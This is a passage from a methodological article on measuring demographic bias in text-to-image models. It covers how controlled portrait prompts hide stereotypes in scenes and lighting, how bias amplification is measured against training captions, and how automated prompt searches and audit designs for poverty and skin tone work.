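All three models are open, so other researchers can regenerate the images and measure the backgrounds for each identity. They could start with the "working class or poor", Black/African American and baseline prompts in XL. If the backgrounds in the "working class or poor" images are also much darker than the baseline's, lighting or exposure becomes a more plausible explanation. Matching backgrounds would be evidence against it, though the light on the face could still differ.

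The models are also old (XL dates from July 2023), and Wilson and colleagues caution that other image generators might give different results. In the later audit by Mucher and colleagues, Black faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5 were about as dark as those from XL, while those from Imagen 4 Fast were much lighter. The very dark skin may therefore have persisted within the Stable Diffusion family, but the audits used different prompts and selected faces differently, so the match could be a coincidence.

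## What a controlled portrait cannot show

Every prompt in the audit of 93 identities specified a neutral background, so the audit can't show where Stable Diffusion puts a homeless person when the prompt doesn't name a setting, or what that person is doing there. A control clause makes skin easier to compare by removing other parts of the picture, but those parts can also contain stereotypes.

### Stereotypes in scenes and objects

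Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) gave an early demonstration in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*. They asked Stable Diffusion for photos of men of different nationalities, each with his car, which a head-and-shoulders portrait would have left out. The American man's car was shiny and new, while the Ethiopian and Iraqi men's cars were in bad condition.

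More specific wording didn't always help. A prompt for an African man and his mansion still produced a simple hut or a broken structure. When the prompt asked for a wealthy African man and his house, the man wore a suit but the house stayed the same. With only one or two pictures shown for each prompt, these examples don't establish how often the model does this.

Bianchi and colleagues did count the results for household objects. They generated 100 images of each object from a plain prompt, such as "a photo of" a front door, and more from prompts that added North America, Asia or Africa. They then used software to find which continent's images the plain ones most resembled. For 99% of front doors and 96% of kitchens, it was North America. No prompt named Europe, so the default may be Western more generally.

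They also tested DALL-E after OpenAI had added measures against stereotyping. Occupation prompts now produced images of people with a range of skin tones, but an African man was still shown next to a more worn-down house than an American man was. An auditor who measured only faces would have recorded the improvement in skin tones but missed the difference between the houses.

A strict template also removes variation in facial expression. *GLEaN* (2026) reports that darker skin in Stable Diffusion XL's images was associated with software predictions of anger. A prompt that requires a "neutral expression" would hide this association if it is real. The emotion software could also be more likely to label darker-skinned faces as angry, so people should check its labels first.

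Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (*Stable Diffusion Exposed*, 2024) studied how Stable Diffusion fills the parts of a picture that the prompt doesn't describe. They wrote prompts in sets of three, identical except for the word "person", "man" or "woman", and used the same starting noise within each set. One collection of photo captions alone supplied 51,219 sets. They used software to list the objects in each image, then compared the objects with the prompt and with maps of which words had influenced which parts of the picture.

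Objects that the prompt named mostly appeared at similar rates for men and women, while objects that the model added did not. For an equal number of prompts about men and women, their bias score is:

score = M / (M + F)

A score of 0.5 means an object appears equally often in the images for men and for women, and a higher score means it appears more often with men. With prompts from one caption collection, Stable Diffusion 2.0 scored 0.91 for baseball teams, 0.31 for children and 0.22 for salad. Backgrounds also differed. With prompts from another collection, stone buildings scored 1 and dirt fields 0.17, although some scores in that collection may be based on as few as five appearances.

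The finding about named objects is less certain. Wu and colleagues detected no significant difference for them in most collections, but a real difference could have been too small to detect. They advise users to name more of the objects they want. A control clause such as "neutral background" works in the same way, by specifying a part of the picture that the model might otherwise fill differently for each group. This helps researchers measure skin but makes stereotypes in the setting harder to find.

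### Lighting as a form of bias

Researchers add lighting controls to prompts because they consider variation in light a source of error, but a person looking at the picture sees a dark face whether the cause is pigment or shadow. If a model tends to show poor people in dim light and rich people in bright light, it portrays the two groups differently. Asking for daylight in every prompt, or correcting the light afterwards, would remove that difference from the results.

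There is some evidence that models link light or colour to the subject. *ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) used four models to generate 66,240 images of people in 92 occupations, and a language model to describe each image. Between 95% and 100% of the images of bakers had warm colours, depending on the image model. This share changed by only about 4 percentage points on average between prompts with no setting, a setting that suited a baker and one that didn't, so bakery settings can't fully explain the warm colours. However, bakers are a selected example, and the models may favour warm colours for many occupations.

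A generator can also learn to favour bright images. StyleGAN3, an older type of generator, learns from a second network, the discriminator, which scores how real each picture looks. *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator* (2024) found that this discriminator gave higher scores to brighter images and lighter faces. Such scores could lead a generator to produce fewer dark rooms and fewer people with dark skin. StyleGAN3 doesn't use prompts, so this illustrates a possible mechanism and isn't evidence about Stable Diffusion.

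Measuring lighting separately is useful even if it is part of the bias. Developers can't tell from a single measure of apparent skin tone whether their model draws poor people in dimmer light or with darker skin. If the model drew them with darker skin but in brighter light, the two effects would partly cancel, and the measure could understate both.

In principle, the two parts add up neatly. Luminance (Y) is roughly light (E) times albedo (R), so for a group g and a baseline b:

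log₂(Y_g / Y_b) = log₂(E_g / E_b) + log₂(R_g / R_b)

A face with an L* of 44.3 has half the luminance of a face with an L* of 60, a difference of one photographic stop. If the light on the darker face is 24% weaker, lighting accounts for 0.4 stops of the difference and skin for the other 0.6.

The light, E, is hard to determine because estimates of it are unreliable and, as Zeng and Kalantari found, can vary with skin tone. An auditor can still report the apparent colour of the face, and separately report the background's brightness and colour and the direction of the light, so that readers don't mistake the effects of lighting for skin pigment.

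### Whether template results carry over to other prompts

Asking for a portrait can change who appears in the image. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) gave Stable Diffusion four wordings for each of 62 occupations and generated 500 images per combination. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly images of men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly images of women. A test that used only the portrait template would have missed this reversal.

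Kolli and colleagues found that the gender split for mechanics and dancers changed little when the prompt described a setting. They compared prompts with no setting, such as "a photo of a mechanic", with prompts that added a related or unrelated place and activity. Across all three kinds of prompt, 94% to 100% of the mechanics pictured were men and 98% to 100% of the dancers were women, depending on the model. These are some of the strongest associations in the study, and an occupation with a more even split, such as attorney, has more room to change with the wording.

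They also report that 93.3% of the links between an occupation and a visual label didn't change significantly with the wording. That figure is less impressive than it looks because the average label appeared in only 1.2% of images, and a test is unlikely to detect a change in something so rare. Labels for camera framing and similar features appeared in 23.5% of images on average, and only 64.9% of their links were stable. The study also doesn't measure skin tone, which Balestri found could vary even between neutral words for a person.

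Prompts written by users are the most direct evidence of what people ask for. *DiffusionDB* (2022) is a public collection of 14 million images and their prompts from Stable Diffusion's Discord server. *DiffusionDB* warns that its prompts may not represent beginners and that users may write differently for other models. It is also four years old, so it is a poor guide to what people now type into a commercial service.

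Real prompts also make groups harder to compare. *Descriptions of women are longer than that of men* (2024) examined all 1.8 million different prompts in the collection, and its title gives the main result. If users describe women at greater length, the extra words might ask for makeup, a pose or a certain kind of light. Differences between the images then reflect both the model and what users asked for.

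Researchers can instead write prompts about everyday life. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, used 3,217 gender-neutral prompts about activities, objects and situations. The five models they tested generated mostly women in scenes of care and mostly men in scenes of technical or physical work, and underrepresented women in scenes about money. Occupation portraits would not have tested most of these situations.

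Girrbach and colleagues started with about 3.2 million images, 200 per prompt from each model, and kept 2.3 million after excluding those with no person and those that showed both men and women. An open prompt can show how a model depicts people together, but a measure that needs one gender per image discards that information.

### Automated searches for biased prompts

A template can find bias only in the wordings it contains. Two methods published in December 2025 search for other prompts automatically.

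In the method from Plitsis and colleagues, a language model writes a prompt piece by piece while small classifiers inspect the image model's internal activity and predict, for example, whether it is drawing a man. The program keeps several partly written prompts at each step, choosing those with the highest value of:

J(s) = log P(s) + λ · log(average P(a | s))

P(s) is the probability the language model assigns to the prompt s, and this term keeps the prompt readable. P(a | s) is the predicted probability that the picture shows the chosen attribute a, such as a man, averaged over several noise samples. A larger λ gives more weight to producing the bias.

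They tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and on a version that other researchers had fine-tuned to reduce bias. This is the share of men in images from four sources of prompts:

| Source of prompts | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation template written by people | 53% | 49% |
| Language model alone | 69% | 59% |
| Language model told to favour men subtly | 85% | 73% |
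| Automated search, with λ = 100 | 91% | 76% |

The fine-tuned model looks almost perfectly balanced when tested with the template "A photo of the face of" someone in a given occupation, but other prompts still led it to produce mostly men. Most of this effect didn't require a search for prompts, since telling a language model to favour men gave 73% men, within the margin of error of the search result. The search made a bigger difference in finding prompts that favour women in the original model, where it raised their share from 46% to 66%. It gave no advantage in finding prompts that produced white people in the fine-tuned model.

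Some of the prompts may also not have been neutral. Plitsis and colleagues removed those that revealed the person's gender, which were 22% of the prompts from the search for men in the fine-tuned model. But one of their examples of a prompt that produced women describes an engineer in "a red dress accessorized with a pearl", which strongly hints that the engineer is a woman.

Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues (2025), in *MineTheGap*, used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best candidates and makes variations on them:

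1. A language model writes 15 prompts of up to eight words.
2. The image model draws 15 pictures for each prompt, and the language model writes 15 more specific versions of it.
3. Software scores how well each picture matches each version. If several versions match none of the pictures, the image model is leaving out plausible possibilities.
4. The program keeps the five prompts with the worst results, adds two variations of each and five new prompts, and repeats the process.

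The search ran 50 times for each of four image models. In a survey, people compared pictures from a prompt the search found with pictures from a random prompt. A majority chose the search's prompt as the less biased one in only four of 40 comparisons.

Cohen and colleagues' method doesn't require auditors to specify in advance which kind of bias to look for. They applied it to images generated from "a photo of a nurse" and found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew most nurses in greyscale and that FLUX.1 Schnell often gave them masks. A template that specifies "full color" would hide the tendency toward greyscale, and masks would cover much of the skin that an auditor wants to measure.

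Many of the biases Cohen and colleagues found have no obvious social meaning, such as a dog that always plays on grass. The most common type was a lack of variety in the setting, possibly because language models often add a place when asked for a more specific version of a prompt. The researchers acknowledge that the language model that wrote these versions may also be biased.

Neither search can estimate how common a bias is in use. For that, an auditor needs to know how often people write each kind of prompt:

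overall share = Σ w(s) · b(s)

Here b(s) is the share of images showing men for prompt s, and w(s) is the share of requests that use that prompt. The searches look for extreme values of b and don't measure w. For example, suppose 95% of images show men when a request for a scientist includes "with intense focus", and 65% do when it doesn't. If one request in a thousand included the phrase, the overall share would be 65.03%. If a fifth did, it would be 71%. People may rarely type a prompt even if a language model rates it as natural.

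The searches are best for finding faults to investigate. They can show that a model is biased on some prompts, but finding no such prompts doesn't show that none exist.

### Test prompts and training captions

A model amplifies bias if its images are more skewed than its training data. The result depends on which training images an auditor compares them with. Seshadri and colleagues measured amplification for gender as:

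A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

G is the percentage of women in the generated images for an occupation, and T is the percentage in the training images. A is how many percentage points further G is from 50% than T is. In an example about engineers, women are 25% of the training images and 10% of the generated ones, so A is 40 − 25 = 15 points. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average A was 12.57 points.

Much of this came from comparing different kinds of text. The test prompts never mentioned gender, but 59.5% of the training captions did. People are also more likely to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions stated the gender of 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones.

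Suppose 1,000 training images of mechanics show 200 women and 800 men, and the captions don't mention gender for 32% of the women and 70% of the men. Those captions belong to images of 64 women and 560 men, so about 10% of the people in them are women. A model that copied this pattern exactly would draw about 10% women for the prompt "mechanic". Compared with the 20% in the full set, it would seem to have halved the share of women, even though it had matched the images whose captions, like the prompt, don't mention gender.

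Seshadri and colleagues made the comparison fairer in several ways:

| Training captions used for comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| Any that mention the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Only those without words for gender | 8.66 points |
| Those most similar to the test prompt | 6.76 points |
| Those most similar, without words for gender | 4.35 points |
| Captions also used as the prompts | 0.68 points |

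The last result is low partly because many captions state the person's gender, and the model almost always follows it. For captions that don't, amplification was 2.05 points, so the mismatch explains much of the original figure but not all. After both corrections in the fourth row, amplification was still 8.72 points with the portrait wording, but only 1.11 points with "A photo of the face of".

The auditor's choice of comparison changes the explanation for the bias, and perhaps the remedy, but a user who types "engineer" still gets 10% women. If the cause is a mismatch between prompts and captions, developers could rewrite the captions to resemble real prompts. The same mismatch could affect skin tone if captions mention race mainly for people who aren't white, but Seshadri and colleagues studied only gender.

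Later work supports a large role for the training data without settling how much models amplify its imbalances. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz et al., 2025) labelled almost 200 million people in a dataset similar to the one used for Stable Diffusion. Across thousands of social categories, the share of women in the dataset explained about 64% of the variation in the share of women in the model's images. This doesn't rule out amplification, because the data would still predict the results perfectly if a model doubled every imbalance. The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions in the relevant categories went with pictures of non-white people.

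Amplification also depends on the sampling settings. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) kept trained models fixed and found that changing these settings could increase or reduce bias. A figure for amplification therefore describes the model together with its settings.

Roos and colleagues also point out that studies use the word "amplification" for different comparisons. Bianchi and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion's images with the American workforce, in which 56% of software developers identified as white. The model depicted 99% of software developers as white. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) likewise uses labour statistics for 75 professions and finds that image generators exaggerate existing gender imbalances. Such comparisons show that a model misrepresents the workforce, but they can't show whether the distortion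 began in the training data. Wilson and colleagues use "amplification" for changes between versions of Stable Diffusion.

### Choosing between controlled and open prompts

The right prompt depends on what the auditor wants to know. Four questions about poverty and skin tone need different designs:

| Research question | Prompts to use |
|---|---|
| Does the word "poor" make the model draw people with darker skin? | Controlled portrait |
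| Does the model put poor people in shabbier or dimmer places? | Open scene |
| How often do a service's users get pictures of poor people with dark skin? | Sample of real user prompts |
| How much of the difference in apparent skin tone goes away when the scene is controlled? | Controlled portrait and open scene |

For the first question, the auditor compares "a person who is poor" with "a person" under the same control clause, then checks that the background and lighting match.

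Measuring bias in the backgrounds a model generates requires prompts that don't specify the condition of the room or the lighting, such as "a photo of a person who is poor, at home" and "a photo of a person at home". People can rate the condition of each room after software has covered the person, so that the person's perceived race doesn't affect the ratings. Software can also measure the brightness of the same background.

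To answer the third question, the auditor takes a random sample of recent requests for pictures of poor people and runs them with their original wording and the service's normal settings. Generating one image for each of 1,000 requests would give a margin of error of at most about 3 percentage points for the share of images showing people with dark skin. The sample has to come from the service being audited, because results from an old public collection of prompts would apply to different users.

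Estimating how much of a gap in L* (lightness) comes from the scene requires four batches of images, using prompts with and without "poor", each with and without the control clause. Suppose the gap is 14 points in the open scenes and 9 in the controlled portraits. With 100 images per batch and a standard deviation of 8, the margin of error for the 5-point difference is about 3.2, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The auditor can attribute those 5 points to the scene only if the control clause didn't also change who the model drew.
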